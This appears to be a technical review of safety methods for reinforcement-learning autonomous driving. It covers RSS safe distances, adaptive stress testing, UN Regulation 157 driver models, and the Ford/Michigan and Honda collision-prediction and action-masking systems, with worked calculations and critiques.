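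Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how the RSS safe distance varies with brakes and road grip for two cars travelling at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. Intel, which was using RSS in its test cars, supported the work and employed Weast, so this was not a hostile review. The distances ranged from 1.4 metres, for an ego vehicle with excellent brakes behind a car with poor ones, to 727 metres, for an ego vehicle on ice behind a car with excellent grip. With braking close to that in the first worked example (0.4 to 0.5 g for the ego vehicle and 0.7 to 1.0 g for the leading car, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s²), the distance was 70 metres.

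Much of this variation is hard to measure from a moving car. The driver ahead may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and the ego vehicle's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Slopes and bends reduce the grip available for stopping. Even two cars on the same stretch of snowy road can have different grip, because the leading car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Koopman and colleagues also list events that break the assumptions altogether, including a cut-in that suddenly puts a car too close.

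Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose both are doing 30 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² after one second. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the ego vehicle would stop sooner. But the ego vehicle gets 2 metres closer during the delay and another 2 metres closer before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 4 metres. The original proof avoids this case by assuming that the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for when it is stronger.

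They handle the variation by dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry, flat highway or icy hills, and calculating a separate distance for each. The car switches between them using weather reports, maps and its own sensors. The proof holds within each region, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. This should allow shorter gaps in good weather, but an unexpected patch of ice is still dangerous.

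### Searching for crashes

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that a designer has not thought of. The car's driving system stays fixed, and a second program is trained by reinforcement learning to control the surroundings so that the car crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors.

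At each step, the program lost more points for more unusual actions. If the simulation ended without a crash, it lost another 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. A crash ended the run with no further loss, so the program's best strategy was to find the most likely sequence of events that led to one.

In one of these collisions, the car braked strongly to miss the pedestrian, who then walked into its front corner. Corso and colleagues used RSS to classify the car's behaviour, which was proper at every time step. Correct behaviour under the rules therefore does not guarantee a safe outcome. However, a car controlled by RSS would not necessarily have crashed, because the intelligent driver model, the car-following formula described earlier, controlled this car and the researchers used RSS only to assess its actions. They also used only the basic distance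 rules, without the duty to avoid an accident that someone else is causing.

Most of the crashes that the standard search found were not the car's fault. The researchers considered these a nuisance, so they changed the reward to count only collisions involving improper behaviour. Every collision in the new results included some improper steps, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. An engineer can learn more from that failure than from a crash the car didn't cause, but the filter also removes crashes that the car might have avoided by being more cautious than the rules require.

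In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), Du and Driggs-Campbell tested a deep Q-network on a three-lane highway much like Ford's, with 40 vehicles and no safety layer. A search program looked for crashes by choosing the actions of the eight cars nearest to the ego vehicle. A neural network trained on traffic situations that people had labelled as dangerous or not guided the search. In one of two starting situations, the median share of improper steps in the crashes was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that only rewarded small gaps. Because the test was designed to produce crashes, it doesn't estimate how often the policy would crash in normal traffic.

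### The reply from the authors of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues never promised that an RSS car would avoid every collision. They give the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a highway, which can't guarantee that it won't be hit and could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. They want the car never to cause an accident and to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They also prove that there would be no collisions if every driver followed the rules. In *Vision Zero* they accept that faulty brakes, sensor errors and software bugs can still cause crashes, and they estimate, without offering data, that such failures would affect fewer than 1% of dangerous situations.

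The reply is fairly convincing for the stress test, because no driver can fully control whether a pedestrian walks into a car that is already braking. It is less convincing for hard braking and cut-ins, which are part of ordinary driving. An ego vehicle that hits a reckless driver may not be to blame, but its passengers are still in a crash. For them, how early the car detects the danger and how it responds matter more than who was responsible.

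### Driver models against real cut-ins

Regulators have faced the same question of which crashes a car should be able to avoid. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, sets approval requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by a driver. For a cut-in by a slower car whose sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, it requires the system to avoid a collision if

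time-to-collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds, and it applies at about the time the other car enters the lane. In the cut-in example, the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the limit is 1.18 seconds. The time-to-collision at the lane line is only 1 second, so the regulation would not require the car to avoid the crash. Braking at 4 m/s² from the first sideways movement would have prevented it.

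The regulation also includes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver to help decide which crashes are preventable. In the careful-driver model, the driver starts to react once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver brakes 1.15 seconds later at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time-to-collision is below 2 seconds. The fuzzy safety model projects the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency.

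Mattas and colleagues, who developed the fuzzy model, compared it with RSS and the regulation's formula in simulated cut-ins. RSS and the fuzzy model avoided crashes in which the other car started far ahead and moved over slowly, because they began braking before the situation became an emergency. But RSS also caused some crashes when the other car was close ahead, much slower and moving over gradually. The ego vehicle would have passed in time if it had kept its speed, but RSS made it brake, which put it in the other car's path. An override that always responds to danger by braking can cause the same kind of crash.

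Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the two driver models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, a slower car cut in and the driver braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

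| | Human drivers | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The careful-driver model crashed in three cases that real drivers had survived. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model waits for a fixed sideways distance and then for a fixed time, however fast the other car is moving, so its delay does the most harm in the most urgent cases. Ford's check would probably do worse. If it counts a car as the car ahead only after that car crosses the line, it cannot respond when 63% of these drivers were already braking.

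The comparison is limited because the researchers selected near-crashes, so the human drivers avoided every crash by design, although only three of the 685 events the researchers started from were crashes. They also left out cases in which the driver was distracted or steered away instead of braking. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably no more careful than average. If so, a model of a careful driver should have reacted earlier than these people did, which makes the delay look worse.

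The fuzzy model avoided every crash but often braked with little reason. In five cases it reacted more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had found that it often reacted to cars that never left their lanes in ordinary German motorway traffic. Olleja and colleagues suggest that both models need a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed or the time until it reaches the ego vehicle's path. This could make the careful-driver model react sooner to a fast cut-in and stop the fuzzy model from braking for a slow drift, but they did not test the change.

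## The Ford and Michigan system: a rule and a recurrent collision predictor together

Ford's rule uses only the current gap and closing speed, so it reacts late to sudden braking and cut-ins. Baheri and colleagues, from Ford, the University of Michigan and West Virginia University, kept the rule and added a neural network that forecasts the traffic several steps ahead. If the policy's action breaks the rule, the system replaces the action. If the forecast contains a violation, the car still carries out the action, but the policy receives a penalty in training.

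### Learning from an earlier policy's driving

The researchers first train a policy without the new network, then record a long sequence of states and actions as the finished policy drives in the simulator. Nobody has to label these records, because they already include what happened after each moment.

The network is recurrent, so it processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 35 metres and the closing speed is 8 m/s. If the closing speed was also 8 m/s a second ago, the car ahead is just slower, and the gap will be 27 metres in another second. If the closing speed was zero a second ago, the car ahead is braking hard, and in another second the gap will be 23 metres and the closing speed 16 m/s. Ford's rule treats the two cases alike, but a network with access to the history can learn to distinguish them.

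The network takes in a history of states and actions, including the action that the ego vehicle has just taken. It predicts the state at each step up to the prediction horizon, k, rather than a probability of collision. Baheri and colleagues do not report k, the size of the network, the amount of driving in the log or the accuracy of the predictions, so readers cannot tell how many of the network's warnings were correct.

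The forecast also depends on the ego vehicle's future actions. The network receives the current action but not the later ones, so it has to infer them from how the policy in the log usually acted. If that policy usually braked after closing in on a slower car, the forecast will tend to include the braking. A new policy that doesn't brake in that situation could then get no warning.

### Testing the predicted states

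The system applies the distance-and-speed rule to every predicted state. If any state fails the rule, the system counts it as a predicted collision, even if the cars never touch.

In the earlier example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 36 metres behind a car travelling at 24 m/s. With Ford's values, the rule requires a gap of 33 metres, so the current state passes regardless of which action the policy chooses. The next table shows what a perfect one-second forecast would add.

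| Action now | Predicted gap | Predicted closing speed | Gap must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 30 m | 8 m/s | 39 m | penalty |
| maintain speed | 30 m | 6 m/s | 33 m | penalty |
| brake | 30 m | 4 m/s | 27 m | no penalty |
| brake hard | 30 m | 2 m/s | 21 m | no penalty |

The forecast distinguishes between the actions a second before the rule would intervene, and it favours braking. With a two-second forecast, the result for "brake" depends on the next action. If the car brakes again, the gap is 26 metres at a closing speed of 2 m/s, which passes. If it holds its speed, the closing speed stays at 4 m/s and the gap falls one metre short.

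When both cars hold their speeds, forecasting k seconds ahead makes the rule stricter, with the same effect as changing the 3 seconds in Ford's formula to 3 + k. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, a five-second forecast moves the warning from 33 metres to 63. For the stationary vehicle in the last section, the warning came at 105 metres, but the car needed 112.5 metres to stop. A one-second forecast would move that warning to 135 metres.

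An engineer could get this part of the benefit without a neural network, by penalising violations of a rule that uses a longer time. Baheri and colleagues did not test this. The network can do better than such a rule only when other cars are about to change speed or lane, so comparing the two would have shown how much of the improvement came from predicting those changes.

A longer horizon also leaves more room for error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes how errors build up when a model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. Even without this compounding, a forecast that underestimates the closing speed by 1 m/s for five seconds makes the predicted gap 5 metres too long. The rule also multiplies the closing speed by three, which adds another 3 metres, for a total error of 8 metres against a fixed margin of 15 metres.

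### The algorithm line by line

The published algorithm has 21 lines. It calls the penalty for breaking the rule R_handcraft and the penalty for a predicted violation R_dynamic.

| Lines | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Load the trained predictor and set the horizon k. Create a safe buffer, a collision buffer, the Q-network and its target network. |
| 3–5 | Begin an episode with cars in new positions and read the state. Repeat the steps below until time runs out or the car crashes. |
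| 6 | Choose an action, either the highest-valued one or, with probability ε, a random one. |
| 7–8 | If the action is unsafe, store it in the collision buffer with reward −R_handcraft and replace it with the safe action. |
| 9 | Carry out the action and observe the next state and the reward. |
| 10–12 | If there is a "static collision", change the reward to −R_handcraft and store the step in the collision buffer. |
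| 13–14 | Otherwise, store the step in the safe buffer with its ordinary reward. |
| 15 | Predict the next k states. |
| 16–18 | If any predicted state is a violation, change the reward to −R_dynamic and store the state and action in the collision buffer with that reward. |
| 19 | Draw a training sample, half from each buffer. |
| 20 | Compute the targets. A collision record's target is its reward alone. A safe record's target is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. |
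| 21 | Adjust the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the targets. |

Lines 1 to 14 largely follow the algorithm of Nageshrao and colleagues. One difference is that line 10 has a "static collision" where Ford's version has an actual crash. Baheri and colleagues describe this step in the text as a check of the distance-and-speed rule, so a close approach might also count as a crash. The layout also seems to contain an error, because line 9 as printed applies only to unsafe actions, so a car with a safe action would never move.

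The network makes its forecast in line 15, after the car has carried out the action, so the predictor cannot block any action, even in training. Line 14 has already stored the step as safe, and the new reward in line 17 does not change that record. The algorithm adds a second record with the penalty.

The penalty can apply to the rule's own corrections. Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead and closing at 8 m/s, and the rule replaces "accelerate" with "maintain speed". A second later the gap will be 22 metres, while the rule requires 39, so an accurate forecast marks the replacement as dangerous. It would mark every other speed action too, because even hard braking leaves 22 metres where the rule requires 27. At that point the penalties can't help the policy choose between braking and accelerating, so their main use is to discourage the choices that led there.

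Baheri and colleagues do not give the size of either penalty. Thomas and colleagues derive how large a penalty must be for the best policy to avoid unsafe states altogether. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that a violation occurs within H steps of becoming unavoidable. The penalty must outweigh the difference in reward in the worst case, where the safe policy earns the lowest possible reward forever and the unsafe one earns the highest possible reward until it crashes.

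If each reward lies between −1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, as in the Ford system, the worst safe future is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. When a crash comes five steps after the mistake that caused it, discounting multiplies its penalty by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, in the value of the original decision. To make the mistake worth less than any safe future, a single penalty at the crash would have to exceed 10/0.59 = 16.9 points, or 28.7 points if the delay were ten steps. A correct prediction lets the algorithm apply the penalty at the moment of the mistake, where anything over 10 points is enough. This advantage supports the researchers' argument that the predictor should speed up learning.

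### Fewer collisions, with no printed count

Baheri and colleagues trained three policies for 3,500 episodes of up to 200 steps. One had no safety layer, one had the rule alone, and one had the rule and the predictor. The number of other cars varied randomly between episodes. In tests after every 100 episodes, the policy trained with both components earned a higher average reward than the one trained with the rule alone.

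The researchers then froze the two policies that used the rule and ran 3,000 evaluations with between 6 and 24 other cars. The policy with both the rule and the predictor had "significantly fewer collisions", which suggests that the predictor helped. Some collisions remained, and collisions became more common as traffic grew denser.

The size of the improvement is much harder to judge, because Baheri and colleagues show the collision counts only as bars in a chart and give no totals. They also do not make clear whether they ran 3,000 evaluations at each traffic level or 3,000 altogether. The chart's vertical axis goes up to 30 collisions, which would be a rate of 1% with 3,000 runs per level, or 19% if 3,000 runs were divided equally among the 19 levels, giving each about 158.

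Both rates would be far too high for a real car. The researchers write that in a self-driving car "even a single collision is not acceptable". If each step lasts one second, as in Ford's earlier simulation, a full run at 30 m/s covers 6 kilometres. One collision in 3,000 runs would then be one every 18,000 kilometres, about a year's driving for many people.

It is also unclear what the predictor did during these tests. Baheri and colleagues write that they evaluated the frozen policies "with and without" the learned module. But the algorithm uses the predictor only to add penalties to the training data, and a frozen policy no longer learns from penalties. Probably the predictor was inactive and the collisions fell because the policy had learned to drive more carefully. If the predictor did act, perhaps by replacing actions, the researchers do not describe how.

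Testing each policy with the predictor on and off would have settled this. Repeated training runs would also have helped, because two deep Q-networks can turn out differently by chance. Nageshrao and colleagues averaged their learning curves over 200 training runs, but Baheri and colleagues do not mention repeating theirs.

The rule can also still block brief manoeuvres that would have been safe, because the predictor cannot cancel the rule's overrides. The combined system is therefore at least as strict as the rule alone.

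### Predicting three futures instead of one

A network that gives a single forecast has trouble when traffic could develop in two very different ways. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gap ahead will be 60 metres in a few seconds, and a 20% chance that another car will cut in and leave 15 metres. The average is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 15 = 51 m

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the rule requires a gap of more than 30 metres. The average gap easily meets this requirement, but the gap in the cut-in case does not. The forecast gives a gap that would never occur and obscures the cut-in, which is the only dangerous possibility.

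Training a network to minimise the average squared error, a common method, can push it towards this answer. If the network always predicts 60 metres, it is right 80% of the time and wrong by 45 metres the rest, for an average squared error of 405. If it always predicts 51 metres, it is wrong every time, but the average squared error falls to 324. Baheri and colleagues do not name the error measure they used, so this is a likely weakness of their network rather than an observed one.

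The effect also appears in other predictors. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues at Uber, 2018) shows a car approaching an intersection where it might go straight or turn right. A model that forecast a single path predicted one roughly midway between the two. Such a forecast can even score better on standard accuracy measures. *Multimodal Manoeuvre and Trajectory Prediction for Automated Driving on Highways* (2023) compares models that predict one, three or six futures on recorded highway traffic. When only each model's top forecast counted, the model with one future had the lowest error, and the researchers suspect that it was averaging possible futures.

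*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network* (Baheri, 2020) replaced the single forecast with three. A mixture density network describes the future as a weighted combination of bell curves, and it outputs a weight, a centre and a spread for each curve. In the example above, one curve could be centred near 60 metres with a weight of 0.8 and another near 15 metres with a weight of 0.2. The recurrent part still processes the history, and the network produces three sequences of future states. The algorithm applies the penalty if any state in any sequence breaks the rule, so the possible cut-in would now trigger it.

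Baheri trained the policies for 3,000 episodes and again ran 3,000 evaluations with 6 to 24 other cars. The version with three futures earned a higher average reward and had fewer collisions than the version with one. Collisions still increased with traffic. The collision counts again appear only in a chart.

The algorithm printed in the 2020 paper has no step that replaces an unsafe action. The text still describes the distance-and-speed rule as one of two safety components, but the algorithm uses the rule only to decide when to apply a penalty. If the code matched the printed algorithm, the rule no longer acted as a final safeguard by overriding unsafe actions, and the collision counts from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

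Penalising any dangerous future is cautious, but it ignores how likely each one is. A cut-in with a 1% chance brings the same penalty as one with a 90% chance. Checking more forecasts also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the three forecasts had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a violation, and the errors were independent, about 14% of harmless situations would trigger a penalty. Multiplying the penalty by the dangerous future's weight, which the network already produces, would reduce this problem.

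Three futures may also be too few, since six neighbouring cars that might each brake or hold their speed give 64 combinations. The published check also does not appear to use the width of each bell curve. If a curve is centred on a gap of 35 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the gap has a 31% chance of being under 30 metres, but the centre still passes the rule. A predictor from MIT, covered later, measures its own uncertainty.

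Mixture density networks can also be hard to train, which Cui and colleagues attribute to numerical instability when the output has many dimensions. Their own method makes several forecasts and, during training, adjusts only the one closest to what happened, so each comes to specialise in one kind of behaviour. With three forecasts, its average error six seconds ahead was 2.3 metres, compared with 3.3 metres for a mixture density network. They measured this on city driving data, so the difference may not be the same on a highway.

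*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence that planning for several futures prevents crashes. It tested learned predictors in 50 difficult traffic scenes based on real recordings. One planner considered only the most likely future, so it would also miss the 20% cut-in. It caused collisions in 10% to 16% of the scenes, depending on the predictor. A second planner prepared for several futures, for example by keeping a plan to brake in case a neighbouring car changed lanes, and caused collisions in 2% to 8% of the scenes.

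But better handling of uncertainty can't explain all of that difference. When Bouzidi and colleagues gave both planners perfect forecasts of the other cars' movements, the first still collided in 12% of the scenes and the second in 2%. The second planner also drove more slowly. Both planners used the forecasts while driving, whereas Baheri's predictor only influences training.

### Dangers that the rule and the inputs leave out

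The predictor applies the distance-and-speed rule to its own forecasts, so the rule's weaknesses would remain even if the forecasts were perfect. A forecast of tailgating at equal speeds, or of a faster car cutting in two metres ahead, might bring no penalty.

The rule can also reject a future that is easy to handle. For example, it rejects a forecast of a 40-metre gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s, even though the ego vehicle would need only 12.5 metres to match the other car's speed by braking hard. The system can therefore report a "predicted collision" when its forecast is correct but the situation would never have led to a collision.

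The choice of inputs may be a more basic problem for cut-ins. Baheri and colleagues state that 18 numbers describe the six nearest cars, but they list only each car's distance and relative speed along the road, which makes 12. The researchers do not identify the other six, which could be one more measurement per car, perhaps its sideways position. Baheri's follow-up has the same list and total. By contrast, Nageshrao and colleagues list 24 numbers, including each car's sideways distance and sideways speed.

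If the published list is complete, a drifting car looks the same to the predictor as one that is staying in its lane. Suppose the nearest car ahead in the left lane is 15 metres away and starts to move right. Its distance and speed along the road need not change. When the simulator reassigns it from the left lane to the centre lane, the gap ahead of the ego vehicle drops from 60 metres to 15. The predictor can learn that such jumps sometimes happen, but its inputs give little indication of when one is about to happen.

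There might be indirect clues to other drivers' intentions. For instance, a driver catching up with a truck is more likely to change lanes. But the state includes only the nearest car ahead in each lane, so it would leave out the truck in front of that driver. This weakens the researchers' argument that their choice of inputs lets the system take those intentions into account.

If the six missing numbers are sideways positions, the recurrent network could infer a drift from how they change over time, and this problem would largely disappear. The simulation's random lane changes would still limit what the network could learn, because a car that changes lanes at random gives less warning than one whose driver has a reason to change.

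### How a false alarm changes the learned value

Because the algorithm stores a flagged step twice, one action in one state can have two conflicting targets. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving normally and maintains its speed. The step earns a reward of −0.03, and the next state has a value of −0.25, which is what Ford's average of about −0.025 per decision adds up to over time. The target in the safe buffer is

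−0.03 + 0.9 × (−0.25) = −0.255

Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts a collision and the penalty is 5 points. The collision buffer then holds the same state and action with a target of −5. The network's estimate settles at the average of the two targets, weighted by how often training draws each one, as it does with the contradictory records in Ford's buffers.

Suppose also that braking in this state is worth −0.6, because it slows the car needlessly. Maintaining speed is the better choice, but the table shows how quickly the false alarm reverses the ranking.

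| Share of draws with the penalty | Learned value of "maintain speed" | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.26 | maintain speed |
| 5% | −0.49 | maintain speed |
| 10% | −0.73 | brake |
| 50% | −2.63 | brake |

The change comes at about 7%. With a penalty of 10 points it would come at about 3.5%.

Sampling half of each batch from the collision buffer makes this worse. Suppose the safe buffer holds 100,000 records and the collision buffer 5,000. Training then draws each collision record 20 times as often as each safe one. If the car meets nearly the same situation 100 times and the predictor gives one false alarm, the penalised record accounts for about 17% of the draws for that situation. The learned value falls to about −1.05, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would be enough to make the policy brake for no reason.

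The two records can also weaken a correct warning. If training draws them equally often, the estimate for a dangerous action settles at −2.63 instead of −5, at least until the later crash lowers the value of the next state. The extra sampling helps because it gives the penalty more weight. The safe record can also help when the predictor flags every available action, because the penalised targets are then all the same and only the safe records show which action leads to the better outcome.

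*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already avoided the conflict. Baheri and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own. A second network estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The algorithm multiplies that probability by a fixed penalty and subtracts the result from the usual target. Each step has one target, which still includes the value of future rewards.

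In the example, a 2% estimate of danger would lower the target from −0.255 to −0.355, and the policy would still maintain its speed. A confident false alarm would do as much harm as before, lowering the target to −5.255. But the algorithm does not apply the full penalty when the estimated probability of danger is low, and it can still rank two dangerous actions by what follows them.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward is lost by adding their penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty loses at most the penalty multiplied by the fraction of time the original best policy spends in danger states. With a penalty of 5 and 1% of the time spent in danger states, the loss is at most 0.05 per step. At 20%, the limit is 1, which is the entire range of the reward, so the guarantee no longer rules out any loss.

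That result shows why the strictness of the distance-and-speed rule matters, although it doesn't apply directly to Baheri's algorithm, which computes its targets differently. In heavy traffic, a good driver may often be closer to other cars than the rule allows, so a penalty large enough to prevent crashes could also make the policy too cautious.

### Retraining the predictor as the policy changes

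The predictor learns from one policy's driving, but the algorithm uses it to evaluate another policy that is still changing. The logged driving comes from a policy that has finished training, so it probably includes fewer crashes and fewer examples of serious danger than driving from a policy early in training. The new policy takes many random actions at first and enters situations that the old one avoided. Both differences are forms of distribution shift, and they make the predictor least reliable early in training, when the new policy is changing fastest.

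Other drivers also respond to the ego vehicle. They cut in more often when its policy leaves large gaps than when it follows closely. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the resulting mismatch between recorded data and actual driving the dynamics gap. They found no strong link between a predictor's accuracy on fixed recordings and how well a simulated car drove with it. The link became strong when they measured accuracy while the car was driving with the predictor, because other cars could then react to the car.

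Prediction errors can grow considerably even when other cars don't react to the ego vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues tested three full-sized predictors whose best forecasts were off by an average of 0.5 to 0.6 metres on ordinary test data. In the 50 difficult scenes, which were simulated with other cars following their recorded paths, the average error rose to between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the difficulty of the scenes. A safety layer most needs accurate predictions in difficult scenes like these.

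Baheri and colleagues proposed retraining the predictor as the policy changes. They would train the policy for perhaps 100 episodes, collect new driving data, update the predictor, and repeat until the results settle. To save work, each update would build on what the predictor had already learned instead of starting again. They expected retraining to reduce collisions further but did not test it, and Baheri's follow-up still uses a predictor trained in advance.

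Thomas and colleagues later applied the same idea to simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or hitting their heads. Their algorithm retrains a group of prediction models after every episode. It earned rewards similar to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer safety violations. Prediction is simpler for these robots than in highway traffic because there are no other drivers, but the experiment shows that a predictor and a policy can improve together.

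Retraining the predictor in Baheri's system would not remove the penalties that older versions had put in the collision buffer, so training would keep drawing old false alarms even after the predictor had improved. The algorithm would need to delete the old penalties or recheck them with the new version. Retraining also cannot supply sideways measurements missing from the inputs or correct the rule that decides which forecasts are dangerous.

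## Honda's intersection system: predictions that forbid actions

In the Ford and Michigan system, a predicted collision brings a penalty in training, but the car still carries out the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) describes a system built at Honda for turning left at a junction without traffic lights, where cars on the main road have the right of way. The system predicts where every car will be and masks any action that could lead to an overlap, so the car cannot take it. If no actions remain, the car waits.

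### Projecting every car forward

The ego vehicle can either wait at the junction or go with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². A deep Q-network estimates the value of each of these four actions.

The predictor uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements, rather than a neural network. It assumes that each car will keep its current velocity. The system then adds a margin around every predicted position, which starts at 2 metres to allow for detection errors and grows with the square of the time ahead. Isele and colleagues fitted this growth to the measured errors of constant-velocity forecasts, aiming to cover six standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error). Quadratic growth makes sense because a car that accelerates steadily at a rate a is ½at² ahead of its forecast position after time t.

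The system gives the ego vehicle a smaller margin because it already has that vehicle's planned path and acceleration. For each action, the system compares the predicted regions at every step until the turn is complete, and masks the action if the ego vehicle's region overlaps another car's at any step.

Suppose the ego vehicle starts from a standstill and must travel 16 metres to clear the near lane, where another car is 100 metres away and moving at 15 m/s. The table gives the other car an invented margin of 2 metres plus 0.5t², which allows for an acceleration of 1 m/s², and ignores the ego vehicle's margin.

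| Action | Time to clear the lane | Other car's predicted distance | Distance minus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go at 0.5 m/s² | 8.0 s | −20 m (already past) | −54 m | masked |
| go at 1.0 m/s² | 5.7 s | 15 m | −3 m | masked |
| go at 1.5 m/s² | 4.6 s | 31 m | 18 m | allowed |
| wait | – | – | – | allowed |

The middle acceleration would work if the other car held its speed, but the mask forbids it because that car might speed up. The fastest start is the only safe way to go, and a rule that always slows down in response to danger would never select it.

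Assuming one path per car keeps the computation small. If six cars each had four possible actions, they would have 4,096 combinations in one step and about 10³⁶ over ten steps. With one path each, the system needs only 50 comparisons to check an action against five other cars over ten steps. But the forecast leaves out how drivers react to each other, except to the extent that the margin covers it. It also doesn't account for an approaching car turning off before the junction, so the ego vehicle may wait for a car that would not have crossed its path.

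A learned predictor can replace the constant-velocity forecast. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) describes a system for turning left through crowds of pedestrians. It uses recurrent neural networks to estimate the current situation and forecast the pedestrians' paths from noisy observations, then masks any action for which it predicts a collision.

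### What the policy learned

The policy still chooses among the actions the mask allows. The patent application for the system, *Reinforcement Learning On Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei Sarvedani and Fujimura, 2019), compares two situations in which a car approaches at the same distance and speed. If a stream of traffic follows the car, a human driver might pull out quickly to avoid a long wait for another gap. If the road behind it is empty, the same driver would let it pass. The mask may allow a fast start in both cases, so the policy has to learn when to use it.

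Isele and colleagues trained networks for two objectives, reducing braking by other cars and keeping larger distances from them. For the first, the network earned 1 point for completing the turn and lost 0.1 for every time step in which another car braked. For the second, it earned a reward that increased with the smallest distance to any other car during the turn, and received a penalty if it ran out of time.

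They trained and tested the networks in simulation, and no collisions occurred. They compared the networks with a policy that chose at random from the actions the mask allowed. The network trained for distance more than doubled the minimum distance, which settled at around 35 metres on average. It also reduced braking, but not as much as the network trained to reduce braking. The braking network gained less distance because it could pull out close behind a passing car without making anyone brake.

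Early in training, the distance network often passed within 10 metres of other cars. It improved partly by learning to wait more often, and more trials ended in a timeout. A larger timeout penalty reduced timeouts but brought back more of the close passes. The random policy rarely timed out.

The timeouts understate how long the car might wait, because the clock started only once the mask allowed the car to go. A timeout therefore means the policy failed to use an opening.

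The safety result is encouraging, but trials without a collision cannot show that the true collision rate is zero. Even 1,000 such trials would be consistent with a crash in about 0.3% of turns. The simulated drivers also braked for the ego vehicle, which would have prevented some crashes that the mask missed.

Honda also tried left turns with a real car in Mountain View, California. The car had six lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, and three radars. Isele and colleagues give no figures for these drives, so the drives show only that the system could run on a car.

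### A probability bound that depends on the other driver

Isele and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that another car leaves its margin. They start from Chebyshev's inequality, which states that the probability of a random quantity being at least k standard deviations from its average is at most 1/k². For three deviations, this is 1/9, or 11%. A car that is farther away than predicted poses no danger, so they count only errors in the other direction and halve the limit:

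1 / (2k²)

This gives 5.6% for three deviations. They then reach a much lower figure by separating a driver's deliberate response from random noise. In their example, the total standard deviation is 5 metres, made up of 4 metres for control and 3 metres for noise. The numbers fit because the squares of independent deviations add up: 4² + 3² = 5². The calculation goes as follows:

1. The margin is three total deviations, or 3 × 5 = 15 metres.
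2. The other driver responds by moving two control deviations away from danger, or 2 × 4 = 8 metres.
3. Noise would now have to move the car 15 + 8 = 23 metres to take it out of the margin on the dangerous side.
4. This is 23/3, or about 7.7 noise deviations.
5. The limit is therefore 1 / (2 × 7.67²), or about 0.9%.

The second step assumes that the other driver helps. If the driver instead moves the same 8 metres towards the ego vehicle, perhaps by speeding up to get through first, noise has to add only 15 − 8 = 7 metres. This is about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise, so the limit rises to 1 / (2 × 2.33²), or about 9%.

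The next table extends the calculation to a driver who does not respond and to a margin of six deviations, the intersection system's target. Only the top left figure follows from Isele and colleagues' example. The others are hand calculations with the same formula.

| Margin | Driver moves 8 m away | No response | Driver moves 8 m closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m (three deviations) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
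| 30 m (six deviations) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

With the wider margin, the limit stays below 1% even when the driver moves closer, but the ego vehicle must pass up many more gaps.

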